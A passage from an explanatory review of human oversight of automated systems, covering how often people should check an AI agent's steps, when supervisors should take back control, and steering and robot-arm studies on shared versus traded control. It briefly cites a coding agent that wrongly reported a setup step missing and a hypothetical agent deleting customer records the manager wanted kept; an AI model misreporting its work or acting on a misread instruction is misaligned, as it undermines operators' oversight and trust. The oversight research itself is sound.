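| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 10 seconds | 17.4 seconds (7.5%) |
| *Overcooked* | 16 | 93% | 10 seconds | 49.0 seconds (15.6%) |

Across the three, average time fell 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. Participants spent more time confirming in total, although each confirmation was 38% shorter because they had fewer steps to consider. They made up for this by spending 17% less time diagnosing and 22% less time redoing. Nearly all the benefit came from errors early in the task, where intermediate checks cut the time by about 29%. The checks saved about 2% for errors in the middle and added 4.5% for late errors.

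Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred intermediate checks, seven preferred a single check at the end and two had no preference. Most (77%) disagreed that the checks disrupted their work. Some said that with only a final check they didn't know where to start looking for the mistake. People expected to need few checks on the shopping task because it seemed trivial, and were frustrated when the agent still got it wrong.

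The 13.54% time saving comes only from trials that contained an error, so it probably overstates what the schedule would achieve with agents of the assumed reliability. About a third of those agents' runs would have no errors, and intermediate checks would only add time to those runs. Each participant also did one error-free trial, but it had no counterpart under the other schedule and so couldn't be compared. However, a real run may contain several errors, and early checks would then save more time.

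Participants also never tried checking after every step, or at points chosen by some simpler rule. Zhou and colleagues covered this only in simulation. They placed checks at random in the same three tasks, with various average frequencies, and simulated 5,000 runs for each. Their schedule did slightly better in every task than the best random one, which used the same number of checks, so most of the gain came from choosing the right number and a little from the placement.

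The model gives the same weight to a minute of waiting for the agent as to a minute of inspecting its work. That suited the experiment, where waiting took up 78% of the average trial and people had nothing else to do. An operator who can leave would weigh the two differently. The sleeping manager loses almost nothing when the agent repeats an hour of work, but a question at 3 a.m. is very disruptive. Adjusting the formula to reflect this would put more time between checks.

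Posts by users of OpenClaw, an AI agent for everyday tasks, are consistent with this. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) found that users who described the agent's work as useful set their limits before a run or reviewed the outcome afterward. One had a single rule that nothing went out without a human. Users complained when the agent asked about a step they had already approved, or asked somewhere they couldn't answer. They did not mind being able to watch, and one praised a display that showed the agent's steps without requiring a response. The posts are not a controlled comparison, but they suggest that the 81% preference may not hold for people who have walked away from the screen.

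### Choices that are neither right nor wrong

One task in the first study was to book a clean hotel in Manhattan for July 4 to July 12, at a good price and within walking distance of several cafes. The agent sometimes picked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport connections. In two hotel trials, people failed to identify an error, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to ambiguity about what counted as wrong. They call the agent's choice "arguably suboptimal" but not objectively wrong, and they limit their model to tasks whose results are clearly correct or incorrect.

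The model leaves out much of what an operator might want from a checkpoint. Booking July 9 instead of July 4 is an execution error, and the model can calculate how much time an early check would save. Whether better transport is worth a higher price depends on the traveler, who never told the agent and may not have decided. A check that shows the hotel might help the traveler decide, but the formula includes only the inspection and repeated work that a check avoids.

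At least one participant wanted the other benefit too. After getting a result far from what they had wanted, this person said that if the agent had stopped earlier, "maybe I could have clarified what my intentions were". The test with 48 people could not measure this benefit because it gave participants a description of the expected result, and clicking on a wrong step showed the agent where the error was but gave it no new information about the goal. The 13.54% is therefore a reduction in time spent repairing execution errors and does not measure how much of an operator's intent reached the agent.

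The model could perhaps cover intent if any step the operator would object to counted as incorrect. The deletion of lapsed customers would then have a low probability of being correct, and the scheduler would place a check close to it. Zhou and colleagues suggest a similar use of probabilities to choose which parts of a plan a person must review. But somebody has to supply the probabilities, and Zhou and colleagues propose starting from benchmark results and adjusting them as users give feedback. Benchmarks measure success against a stated goal, so an agent that reliably deletes inactive records would get a high score for the step the manager would have stopped.

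Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, separates the two probabilities. The agent reports its confidence that an action advances the task as it understands it, and separately its uncertainty about whether the request leaves out critical details. If somebody asks for a shirt without naming a size or color, an agent can be very confident in its search and very unsure about the request. The agent asks for clarification when its uncertainty about the request reaches a set threshold, so the decision to ask doesn't depend on how reliable its clicks are. This only works if the agent notices that something is missing.

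Another difficulty is that, in the model, a confirmed step stays correct. The manager might approve the merged records at 10 p.m. and change their mind about shared households at midnight. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that people's criteria for a correct result are subjective and can change. A check could therefore be useful long after the steps it covers were confirmed.

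### What greater reliability changes

For long runs with rare errors, the formula reduces to a simple approximation. Let c be the time a check takes, q the chance of an error in each step, and d and r the times to inspect and redo one step. Checking every n steps costs c/n per step. An error happens in roughly nq of the stretches between checks, and on average the user inspects about half the stretch and the agent redoes about half. The expected repair cost per step is therefore about qn(d + r)/2. The total is lowest when

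n = √(2c / (q(d + r)))

With the simulated image-editing times (10 seconds to confirm, 3 to inspect a step and 10 to redo it), the best gap between confirmations is about five steps at 95% reliability and 12 at 99%. Cutting the error rate to a fifth therefore slightly more than doubles the gap.

Agents have become more reliable since the results that Zhou and colleagues cite, which showed success rates of 30% to 60% on several multi-step benchmarks. One of these, OSWorld, tests agents on ordinary computer programs. By August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% on the benchmark's current version. Longer jobs still go wrong often. On OSWorld 2.0, where GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task according to OpenAI, Steel.dev's leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% when partly finished tasks earn credit but 41.7% when only complete success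 counts. Checks for execution errors can therefore be further apart than the 2026 experiment assumed, but a long job may still need several.

If an agent never made execution errors, the model would schedule no check before the end, and the agent would carry out "clean up the customer database" exactly as it understood the instruction. Perfect execution would not reduce a 10% chance that the manager wanted to keep the lapsed customers. Greater reliability could even make the result worse, since a less reliable agent might have failed at an earlier step and brought the manager back in time to correct the misunderstanding.

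A rule for these cases has to account for how much the answer would change. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives such a rule, extending Horvitz's reasoning to a series of questions. For each question, the agent estimates how much better its best action would be, on average, after hearing the answer than it is now. It asks the question with the largest gain if that gain outweighs the burden of asking, then repeats the calculation. Under this rule, a question about deleting lapsed customers remains just as valuable when the agent gets better at running the deletion script.

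Dong and colleagues write that no amount of model capability can resolve an ambiguous request "without external input". This is true of a request such as "book a flight to London" when the agent has no other information. But external input doesn't have to be a new answer from the operator. In one of their tests, the agent sees which flights a person chose in five earlier rounds and can infer some of that person's preferences. A more capable agent may learn more from such evidence and so need to ask fewer questions about intent. Whether it does depends on what evidence exists and how well the agent interprets it, which is separate from how reliably it carries out each step.

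### Choosing checking effort and handovers together

Time is also a poor measure of what an unreviewed action can cost. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) weighs the cost of reviewing one action, c, against the expected harm from leaving it unreviewed, h. A parameter β measures how much harm grows as errors spread through other unreviewed actions. When reviewing costs more than the harm, the best share of actions to leave unreviewed is

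a = (c − h) / (2βh)

up to a maximum of 100%. If h is 30% of c and β is 1.5, that share is 78%, so a person should review a little over a fifth of the actions. If h exceeds c, a person should review everything. The formula sets how much to review but not which actions, and the manager's agent would still need a realistic h for the deletion.

*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) presents a fuller model in which the supervisor can also hand control back and forth. In one mode, a person directs the work with an AI's help and chooses how much effort to spend checking it. In the other, the AI works alone with only a small automatic safeguard. The model solves for the person's action on the project, the checking effort and the rate of handover together. These choices affect one another, since careful checking now can reduce later errors and make it safer to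 hand the work back.

The model assumes that errors come in clusters. Yan and colleagues illustrate this with a coding agent that tried to read a script from the wrong location and later reported that a setup step was missing, although it had seen the step in the code. They call a wrong action an action incident and a wrong belief about the project a state incident. The rate of new incidents is

rate = baseline + sum of the effects of past incidents

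with each effect fading over time. Checking weakens the effects of past incidents, but in the simulations it leaves the baseline unchanged.

There is some evidence that incidents cluster. Yan and colleagues fitted their model to records of coding agents and tested it on 78 further sessions containing 52 incidents. It predicted the timing and type of incidents better than a similar model that ignored past incidents. A history-based model also did better on a second set of 950 agent runs. These results show that past errors help predict later ones, but they do not show that human checking would stop one error from leading to another, as the control model assumes.

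The supervisor sets the rate of handovers rather than their exact times. At a rate of two per hour, the average wait is 30 minutes and the chance of a handover within 15 minutes is 39%. The model also penalizes each handover, which discourages frequent switches. Yan and colleagues say the model covers sustained supervision, and that an emergency would need an immediate override outside the model.

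A policy trained by trial and error in a simulated project was scored on quality, operating costs, risk and handover fees together. When the AI started in control, the policy scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 for leaving the AI in charge throughout. When the person started in control, it scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for keeping the person in charge. In runs that started with the AI in control, the person was in control 0.9% of the time when error contagion was at half its standard strength, 46.4% at standard strength and 73.6% at one and a half times that strength. Raising the fixed cost of human work from 75% to 125% of its standard level cut the person's share of the time from 76.0% to 13.7%.

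Those percentages depend on invented costs and an invented effect of checking, so a company can't use them to decide how much supervision it needs. The more useful result is that a recent cluster of errors is a reason to keep checking even after the work looks sound again, while a quiet period is a reason to return control to the system. Yan and colleagues assume that the supervisor sees incidents promptly, and they expect that delayed detection could make sustained supervision more valuable.

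A quiet period is much weaker evidence that the agent is doing what the operator wants. An agent that deletes lapsed customers using valid commands and accurate information about the table causes neither kind of incident, unless somebody has already prohibited deletion. The manager's database could therefore lose 41,200 customers during a quiet period, which in the model is a reason to leave the AI alone.

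## Driving simulator experiments on shared and traded control

Researchers have compared shared and traded control most directly in driving, where the same controller can steer a simulated car with the driver or take turns with them. Direct comparisons are still rare, and De Winter and colleagues name only two: a 2010 field test of unmanned military vehicles by Metcalfe and colleagues, and a simulator study by van Dintel and colleagues. Other experiments compare shared control with manual driving, or vary how much authority the driver keeps.

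### How haptic shared control works

In haptic shared control, a motor on the steering column lets a controller turn the same wheel as the driver. The controller calculates the steering angle that would keep the car on its intended path and applies a torque (a turning force) in proportion to how far the wheel is from that angle:

torque = k × (controller's angle − actual angle)

The gain k determines how hard the motor pulls. In *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions*, Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues (2020) used a weak setting of 5.96 newton-meters per radian and a strong one of 18.46. If the wheel is 30 degrees away from the controller's angle, the motor pulls with 3.1 newton-meters at the weak setting and 9.7 at the strong one. On a wheel 38 centimeters across, that is like hanging about 1.7 or 5 kilograms from the rim. Huijsing, Pool and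 colleagues (2026) write in *Acceptance of Haptic Shared Control Design Choices for Car Steering* that designers often choose such settings by rule of thumb.

Drivers override the motor by gripping harder and tensing opposing muscles, which stiffens their arms. They yield by relaxing while keeping their hands on the wheel. As a rough model, the driver's arms are a second spring with stiffness h. Ignoring the force that returns the wheel to center, it settles at

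actual angle = (k × controller's angle + h × driver's angle) / (k + h)

If the driver and the motor are equally stiff, the wheel stops halfway between their target angles. If the motor is three times as stiff as the driver, the wheel stops only a quarter of the way from the motor's target to the driver's. Griffiths and Gillespie describe this kind of shared control in *Sharing Control Between Human and Automation Using Haptic Interface* as a way for people to express their intentions while feeling what the automation is doing.

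A driver's correction moves the car immediately and can also change the path the controller plans. The controller that Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020) built for *Who's the Boss?* plans six seconds ahead and replaces its plan every 0.3 seconds. Each plan keeps the car near the center of the road and clear of every detected obstacle, without sharp steering. It starts from the current steering angle, so when the driver steers left, the next plan continues from there and the driver and controller push against each other less. The correction changes the car's path to the center of the road, but the controller still aims for the center.

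Van Dintel (2019), in *Highly Automated Driving*, used a controller whose target lane the driver could change just by steering. The controller continuously estimated how soon the car would cross a lane marking. When that time fell below a threshold, it treated the movement as a lane change and guided the car to the center of the next lane over four seconds. It responded sooner if the driver was signaling.

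### Lane keeping and missed obstacles

*Sharing control with haptics* (Mulder, Abbink and Boer, 2012) tested steering guidance on a road with mild curves. In the result that De Winter and colleagues reproduce, the car's largest sideways deviations were smaller on average when driver and controller steered together than when either steered alone. The controller's forces were weak enough for drivers to override, so without hands on the wheel the car stayed on the road but followed it rather poorly. The comparison did not include a controller strong enough to steer well by itself, which a traded system would normally use.

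The improvement over manual driving tends to be small. In one experiment that de Winter cites, drivers on a narrow road averaged 8.7 centimeters from the lane center without guidance and 7.4 with it. On a wider road in another experiment, guidance cut the distance from 23 centimeters to between 14 and 16. But Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2012) proposed haptic control mainly to keep drivers involved so that they could catch the automation's errors, rather than to improve performance.

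In *Cooperative Control and Active Interfaces for Vehicle Assistance and Automation*, Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues (2008) tested this by simulating a sensor fault that switched off the automation without warning just before a curve. The drivers who had been sharing the steering kept the car in its lane, while all those who had left the steering to the automation ran off the road. The result supports Abbink's argument, although a missing warning and a curve immediately ahead are about the worst conditions for a driver taking over.

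In *Who's the Boss?*, Bhardwaj and colleagues gave both partners something to miss. Eleven people drove a simulated vehicle at 10 meters per second along a road with ten obstacles per run, and had about four seconds to avoid each one. Two of the ten were invisible to the driver, another two were undetectable to the controller, and both could detect the remaining six. Each person drove three runs under each of three arrangements:

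- With haptic shared control, driver and controller steered together.
- With "autopilot", the controller steered until the driver pressed a button to take over.
- With "active safety", the driver steered until the controller foresaw a collision and took over.

| Arrangement | Obstacles hit when both could detect them | When only the controller could | When only the driver could | All obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
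| Haptic shared control | 1 of 198 | 3 of 66 | 2 of 66 | 6 of 330 (1.8%) |
| Autopilot | 5 of 198 | 4 of 66 | 1 of 66 | 10 of 330 (3.0%) |
| Active safety | 3 of 198 | 19 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 22 of 330 (6.7%) |

A driver or controller working alone hit all the obstacles it could not detect, which were 20% of the total, and no others. All three partnerships hit far fewer than 20%, but their collisions included nine obstacles that either partner would have avoided alone.

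Only active safety clearly differed in collisions, with 19. Many drivers held on to the wheel when the controller swerved around an obstacle they could not see. The difference in collisions between haptic control and autopilot could be due to chance. Haptic control produced tighter maneuvers around the obstacles that drivers avoided, with a typical deviation from the center of 2.48 meters, compared with 2.63 for autopilot and 2.74 for active safety.

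The drivers knew that some obstacles would be invisible to them or to the controller, and they met a new obstacle every four or five seconds, so they had little time to become inattentive. This probably made the autopilot look better than it is, since inattention is the main danger of leaving the steering to a machine.

### Handing control back gradually or at once

Both conditions in Van Dintel's experiment began with traded control. Thirty people sat in a car that drove itself at 100 km/h while they played *Angry Birds* on a touchscreen. Ten times in each of two drives, a stationary car appeared ahead, and a beep and a flashing icon signaled them to take over. They had either five or seven seconds before reaching it.

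In an experiment later published as *Transitioning back from sae-l3 autonomy comparing traded and shared control*, Van Dintel and colleagues tested whether a period of shared control improves the handover from automation to driver. In one drive, the automation switched off completely as soon as the driver braked or turned the wheel firmly. In the other, the same action ended the automatic speed control but left guiding forces on the wheel, which helped the driver change lanes.

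With gradual handover, drivers steered onto a collision-free path earlier, swerved less violently and varied less from one maneuver to the next, but they also passed closer to the stationary car. Reaction times were similar under the two arrangements, at about two seconds with a five-second warning and 2.6 seconds with a seven-second warning. Drivers rated the two about equally useful and satisfying.

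There were four collisions in 300 immediate handovers and one in 300 gradual ones. This difference is not strong evidence for shared control, because in all five cases the driver reacted too late, and the guiding forces, which started only after the driver intervened, could not have helped. In 45 of the 150 immediate handovers meant to have a seven-second warning, a logging error shortened it to five seconds. Van Dintel moved those cases to the five-second group, which left the groups uneven in size.

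The experiment also measured how often and how hard the driver and the controller pushed in opposite directions. These conflicts were stronger with the five-second warning. Both were heading for the same lane, but by the time drivers reacted, they had about three seconds to get around the obstacle, while the controller was still guiding them through a four-second lane change.

### Emergency steering

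Bhardwaj and colleagues' emergency steering experiment gave its 48 drivers even less time. They drove at 60 km/h, and when pedestrians, deer or other vehicles entered their lane about one second ahead, the controller swerved left. For a third of the drivers, the steering wheel had no effect on the car during the swerve. The others could influence the car by steering against either strong or weak guiding forces.

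The controller worked correctly for the first eight obstacles but failed on the last drive. For half the drivers, it did nothing when an obstacle appeared ("idle"), and for the other half, it steered into oncoming traffic when there was no obstacle ("adversarial").

| Driver's influence during the swerve | Collisions when the controller worked | When it was idle | When it was adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
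| None | 0 of 128 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Some, against strong guidance | 6 of 128 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| More, against weak guidance | 29 of 128 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

When the controller swerved correctly, drivers who could influence the steering sometimes spoiled the maneuver, and they did so more often under weak guidance. Weak guidance helped, however, when the controller steered into traffic. Drivers under strong guidance reported recognizing that fault but couldn't overpower the motor in time. The differences in the idle column could be due to chance.

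De Winter uses these results to estimate collisions in 1,000 emergencies if the controller works in 99% of them and behaves adversarially in 1%. If r is the share in which it works, w the collision rate when it works and f the rate when it fails, then

collisions = 1,000 × (r × w + (1 − r) × f)

If the driver has no influence, w is zero and f is 100%, which gives 10 collisions. Strong guidance gives 1,000 × (0.99 × 6/128 + 0.01 × 7/8), or 55, and weak guidance gives 228. Failures account for about 9 of the 55 and 4 of the 228. At 99% reliability, drivers can prevent at most 10 collisions by correcting failures, but they cause 46 under strong guidance and 224 under weak guidance by interfering with correct swerves.

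De Winter adds that full automation would still have the fewest collisions at 75% reliability. The formula gives 250 collisions for automation, 254 for strong guidance and 264 for weak guidance. These estimates are nearly equal, and each adversarial failure rate comes from only eight drivers. If one more driver with weak guidance had avoided the oncoming traffic, the estimate for weak guidance would fall to 232, the lowest of the three. The ranking at 99% reliability is much better supported because it depends mainly on the 128 obstacles that each group met with a working controller.

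However, 99% may not describe the risk realistically. The adversarial failures happened when there was no emergency, and a real car could swerve like that at any time in ordinary driving. Whether automation has an advantage depends on the number of unprovoked swerves per real emergency. De Winter's example assumes about one per 100 emergencies, and automation would lose its advantage at about 36 per 100. Most drivers go a long time between emergencies, so a fault could reach that ratio and still be very rare per mile driven.

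### The case for sharing and the case for trading

Abbink and de Winter developed their positions over ten years of classroom debates. Abbink argues that drivers should share the steering with automation as long as they are responsible for stepping in when it fails. De Winter answered in 2022 that Waymo, a robotaxi company, was already deploying vehicles without a steering wheel, and that Mercedes-Benz had a system that let drivers read the news under certain conditions. But Abbink accepts traded control once a manufacturer takes responsibility for the driving. The two differ mostly over how soon and on how many roads that will happen.

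Abbink expects continuous forces to keep drivers attentive and aware of the system's limits. De Winter replies that a driver who happens to follow the controller's path feels almost no force, and so may not know whether the system is on. Cars on the market need status lights and warnings for this reason. Petermeijer, the third debater, adds that a driver could have both hands on the wheel while thinking about something else, and that there is little evidence either way on long-term use.

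De Winter objects that the silent failure before a curve is extremely unlikely, and that investigators study crashes so that engineers can remove the causes. Abbink points out that carmakers reported almost 400 crashes involving automated driving systems on US roads between July 2021 and May 2022. De Winter answers that the risk should be compared with the lives that automation saves. Abbink's count can't settle this because it doesn't include how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance.

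Abbink also expects drivers who keep steering to keep their skills. De Winter cites motor-learning research in which physically guiding people's movements did not help them learn and sometimes hindered them. He concedes that traded control erodes skill too, and nobody has compared the two over the long term.

Sharing control may also encourage people to drive faster. In an experiment by Melman, de Winter and Abbink, drivers averaged 113.3 km/h with steering guidance and 105.7 km/h without it. Abbink treats this as a design problem. The same experiment supports his view, since drivers did not speed up when the guidance faded above a set speed.

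De Winter's strongest reason for trading control is that people drive badly. About 1.35 million people die on the roads each year, mostly because of human error, and keeping drivers involved lets those errors continue. Petermeijer objects that the law makes drivers responsible for controlling the car, so nearly every crash will be counted as driver error in crash statistics as long as the vehicle works as designed.

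Abbink wants to exclude emergency systems from the debate because they act only when a person would be too slow, whereas shared control by definition concerns tasks that either partner could do alone. De Winter calls this a "No true Scotsman" fallacy, which protects a claim by ruling out the counterexample. The idle failures partly support de Winter. With about a second to react and no help from the controller, 12 of the 24 drivers avoided the obstacle, so the task was not entirely beyond human ability.

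### When the driver and the car want different things

The disagreement over sharing versus trading control is sharpest for lane changes. A controller may start to overtake a truck while the driver wants to stay behind it, or hold the lane while the driver wants to overtake. De Winter expects the opposing forces to annoy people until they turn the system off. He cites a study in which drivers of production cars trusted lane-keeping assistance less than adaptive cruise control, partly because they found the lane-keeping assistance uncomfortable. Software that predicts the driver's next maneuver can prevent some of these conflicts, but its predictions will sometimes be wrong.

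If the controller pulls left to overtake while the driver holds the wheel straight, the opposing forces reveal the disagreement before the car leaves its lane.

But a force on the steering wheel has only a direction and a strength. A driver may resist the car's attempt to overtake a truck for different reasons, and the car should respond differently to each. If the driver's exit is a kilometer away, the car should stay in the lane until the exit. If a motorcycle is in the blind spot, the car should wait for it to pass. If a passenger feels sick, the car should overtake more gently, and if the truck is about to turn off, it should slow down for a moment. The torque could be the same in all four cases. The controller can infer that the driver doesn't want to move left now, but not why, and it would need the reason to decide what to do at the next truck.

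A driver may resist the controller even when both have the same goal. In the obstacle-course experiment, that goal was to avoid a collision. A driver who could not see an obstacle resisted a correct swerve, and a driver who saw an obstacle that the controller had missed also resisted. The resistance was a mistake in the first case and prevented a crash in the second, but a torque sensor could not distinguish the two.

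Sharing control can also produce a harmful compromise. If the driver tries to pass an obstacle on the left and an equally stiff controller tries to pass on the right, the spring model predicts that the wheel will stay in the middle. The car would then hit the obstacle, although either plan alone would have avoided it.

With traded control, the driver can take over and steer exactly as they want, but loses the automation's help. Petermeijer and colleagues compared traded and shared control on a test track, using a controller whose path went very close to a parked car. With traded control, drivers took over, which switched the controller off. With shared control, they steered away from the car while the controller stayed on and pushed back. The drivers preferred shared control under these conditions, although Petermeijer expects both to annoy people in ordinary use.

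A question could draw more information from the driver than either. If the car asks "Overtake this truck?" and the driver replies "No, I'm taking the next exit", the car can use that reason to decide about the next truck too. A plain "no" would reveal no more of the reason than resistance on the wheel does. The driver has time to answer on an open highway, but not when a pedestrian steps out a second ahead of the car.

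The driver can be just as unsure about what the car will do, because a pull on the steering wheel to the left does not show where the maneuver will end. In *The Effect of Complementing Haptic Shared Control with Visual Feedback* (2020), Labrujere, Petermeijer and colleagues therefore projected the controller's intended path onto the scene ahead during overtaking. One version also showed the limits within which the driver could maneuver. Such a display can help the driver decide whether to resist, but the driver can still respond only through the steering wheel.

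### Simple and complex roads

The three debaters agree that whether shared or traded control is better depends on how complex the environment is. They recommend trading on simple roads, where the automation can detect its limits early and give the driver plenty of time to take back control. The 2022 Mercedes-Benz system worked this way, operating on specific stretches of motorway at up to 60 km/h and giving the driver ten seconds' notice.

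The debaters recommend shared control in moderately complex traffic, where the automation may fail without enough warning and a driver who is already steering can correct it. In very complex traffic, such as a crowded city center, they expect even shared control to become unhelpful and the driver to steer alone. They present this as a hypothesis and expect traded control to suit more roads as automation improves.

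Complexity in this sense is about whether the automation can do the driving, not whether it has information about what the driver wants. An empty motorway is easy for the automation even if the driver wants to stop at the next town and has not said so.

### Goals the experimenters chose

In nearly all these studies, the experimenters told drivers to keep to the center of the lane and avoid obstacles, and programmed the controllers to do the same. Lane position, collisions and recovery after a failure measure how well driver and controller achieve these shared goals. A controller that fails to respond to an obstacle has made an execution error, and there is reasonable evidence that sharing control helps drivers correct such errors when they have time to act and the motor is not too strong. The studies provide much less evidence about the specification gap, because drivers had few goals that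 the controller was not already programmed to pursue.

Opposing torque is the closest measure of how much the driver's intent affects what the car does, but it records disagreement without showing whether the car followed the driver or the controller. It can fall because the controller has adapted to the driver or because the driver has given up and relaxed. An experiment could measure the effect of intent by giving each driver a private goal, such as taking a particular exit or keeping a wide distance from trucks, and counting how often the car met it under each control arrangement.

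In *Design intent gets lost in translation*, Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2025) studied owners of cars with partial automation. Ford and Nissan systems at the time were cooperative, meaning that lane centering stayed on while the driver steered within the lane, but Tesla and General Motors systems were not. In every scenario, owners of the cooperative systems were more likely than the other owners to want to steer toward the side of the lane. They were also more likely to want their hands on the wheel when a large vehicle was next to them.

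Mueller and colleagues suggest that the cooperative design may help keep drivers engaged. But the owners chose their own cars, so people who like to steer may have bought cars that let them. The researchers also asked owners what they would want to do, and did not measure how well the cars did it. Still, the study includes a case where drivers want something the controller is not initially set to provide, which is more room beside a truck. With cooperative steering, a driver can get that room by moving the wheel slightly and still have the system's help. Unless the system learns from the correction, the driver will have to repeat it at the next truck.

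## Robots that infer the operator's goal from continuous input

In the driving simulators, experimenters had programmed the controller with the driver's goal. A robot arm that helps someone pick things up from a table usually lacks that information, because the person may want any object within reach. The operator could name the object first, but many designers have the robot infer it from the operator's joystick movements, so that it can start helping before its hand reaches the object. Roboticists call this shared autonomy. Experiments on it come closer than lane-keeping experiments to measuring how well a machine identifies what its operator intends, because the experimenter knows which object the operator is reaching for and the robot has to infer it.

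### From movements to a goal

The robot starts with a list of possible goals and a probability for each. After every movement, it applies Bayes' rule:

new probability of a goal ∝ old probability × probability of the movement if that were the goal

It then rescales the results so that they add up to one. This requires a model of how people steer. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, assume that people take roughly efficient routes, so that a movement becomes exponentially less likely as its cost rises. If the cost is distance, then

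P(movement | goal) ∝ exp(−β × detour)

The detour is the extra distance the movement adds to the trip to that goal. It equals the length of the movement plus the distance left afterward, minus the distance left before. β measures how reliably people pick the better option, as in Jeon and colleagues' model of feedback.

Suppose two cups stand 40 cm in front of the robot's hand, one 15 cm to the left and the other 15 cm to the right. Both are equally likely to be the operator's goal at first, and every 5 cm of detour halves the probability of a movement. The operator moves the hand 10 cm straight ahead, then makes two diagonal movements, each 6 cm to the right and 8 cm ahead.

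| Movement | Detour if the goal is the left cup | Detour if it is the right cup | Probability of the right cup | Robot's share of control (a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 0.8 cm | 0.8 cm | 50% | 0 |
| Ahead and to the right | 6.9 cm | 0.2 cm | 72% | 0.43 |
| Ahead and to the right again | 10.0 cm | 0.5 cm | 90% | 0.81 |

The first movement is equally likely whichever cup the operator wants, so it gives no information about the goal. The second is 2.5 times as likely if the operator wants the right-hand cup than if they want the left, and the third is 3.7 times as likely. Together they make the odds about 9 to 1 in favor of the right-hand cup. The entropy has fallen from one bit to 0.46, so the three movements have provided about half the information that an answer to "left or right?" would have.

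The robot then combines its own command with the operator's:

u = (1 − a) u_human + a u_robot

Here u_human is the velocity the operator commands, u_robot is the velocity that would take the hand to the most probable goal, and a grows with the robot's confidence. Dragan and Srinivasa call this policy blending. Designers can measure confidence in various ways, and in the table, a is the difference between the two probabilities.

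If the operator changes their mind and pushes left at 10 cm per second, the robot still steers toward the right cup at the same speed. With a at 0.81, the hand moves forward at 7.9 cm per second and left at only 0.3. But the robot also uses the push to update its estimate of the operator's goal. A command to move 10 cm left lowers the probability of the right cup to 60% and a to 0.20, which returns most of the control to the operator. Dragan and Srinivasa give such changes of mind as one reason to infer goals from movement rather than have people select them on a screen.

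The robot should count only the operator's commands as evidence of the operator's goal. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, point out that if the robot also counted the movements it caused itself, it would become more confident in whichever goal it already considered likely.

The assumption that operators steer efficiently toward their goal is often wrong. Dragan and Srinivasa saw some people move one joint at a time to make the task easier. Goals are also hard to infer when two objects are in a line, because the same path leads to both until the hand reaches the nearer one, and a slight wobble makes the farther one look more likely.

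### Speed and felt control

Dragan and Srinivasa tested policy blending on eight students. A camera tracked each student's body, and the robot arm copied their arm movements to grasp one of two objects on a table. Under timid assistance, the robot's share of control rose with its confidence but never reached 100%. Under aggressive assistance, the robot took over as soon as its confidence passed a threshold. Each student tried both modes on easy and hard reaches. In half the tasks, the experimenters told the robot the right object, and in the other half, it began by heading for the wrong one.

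A task took about 28 seconds on average. Starting with the wrong object added 30.1 seconds. Aggressive assistance took 19.4 seconds longer overall than timid assistance, but that difference depends on the robot being wrong half the time. Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that aggressive assistance would be faster overall if the robot were wrong in less than 16% of cases. Aggressive assistance was faster for every student on hard reaches when the robot was right about the object.

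Students mostly preferred the faster assistance. But on easy reaches with the right object, some preferred timid assistance, even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Others followed the aggressive robot's movements without realizing they were no longer in control. Feeling in control is therefore a poor measure of how much an operator has conveyed, because someone whose wishes happen to match the robot's plan can feel in control while conveying almost nothing.

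When the aggressive robot headed for the wrong object, students quickly pushed against it, which lowered its confidence and returned control to them. A longer account of this work, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), concludes that the robot's share of control should depend on its confidence in itself and in the user, and on who the user is.

Earlier studies had found conflicting evidence on whether people want to steer. Dragan and Srinivasa cite one by You and Hauser in which people doing a complex simulated task preferred to click on the goal and leave all the movement to the robot. In another, by Kim and colleagues, people grasping objects preferred manual control. Dragan and Srinivasa attribute the difference to task difficulty, since autonomy saved much more time on the complex task. Clicking on the goal is a simple form of traded control, and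 a person can use it to indicate an object just as well as with a joystick, as long as the object is on the screen.

Javdani and colleagues wanted the robot to help earlier. Blending gives little help until one goal stands out, which may happen late on a crowded table. Their method, hindsight optimization, chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals:

expected cost of an action = Σ P(goal) × cost(action, goal)

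The cost includes both the action and finishing the task afterward in the best way for that goal. When the two cups are equally likely, the pulls to the left and right cancel out, but moving forward helps with both, so the robot moves forward immediately. The method plans as though the goal will become certain after the next action, so the robot never acts just to find out what the operator wants. Javdani and colleagues consider this suitable because the operator keeps supplying input anyway, and they expect people would find explicit questions frustrating.

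Ten people with experience in robotics used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, once with hindsight optimization and once with blending. Hindsight optimization was significantly faster and needed significantly less joystick input, but people leaned toward blending. Their average preference was 2.9 on a scale where 1 meant blending, 4 was neutral and 7 meant hindsight optimization. When asked whether they would like to use each method, they gave blending 4.9 out of 7 and hindsight optimization 4.1. Neither preference result was statistically significant with so few people. Participants recognized that hindsight optimization was faster but felt more in control with blending, and one disliked the feeling that the robot had a mind of its own.

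Hindsight optimization and blending were closer on whether the robot did what people wanted. Some of those who preferred hindsight optimization let the robot do most of the work and only nudged it toward the right object. Those who preferred blending often gave input that opposed the robot's assistance, and one person's input would have opposed it even if the robot had known the correct object. Javdani and colleagues take this as a sign that the robot was not doing the task the way the person wanted, in which case identifying the object closes only part of the specification gap.

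Some people may value control for its own sake. *SAPS* (2026) cites a study of 17 people, four with spinal cord injuries, in which some preferred keeping control to getting the best performance.

### Adding gaze

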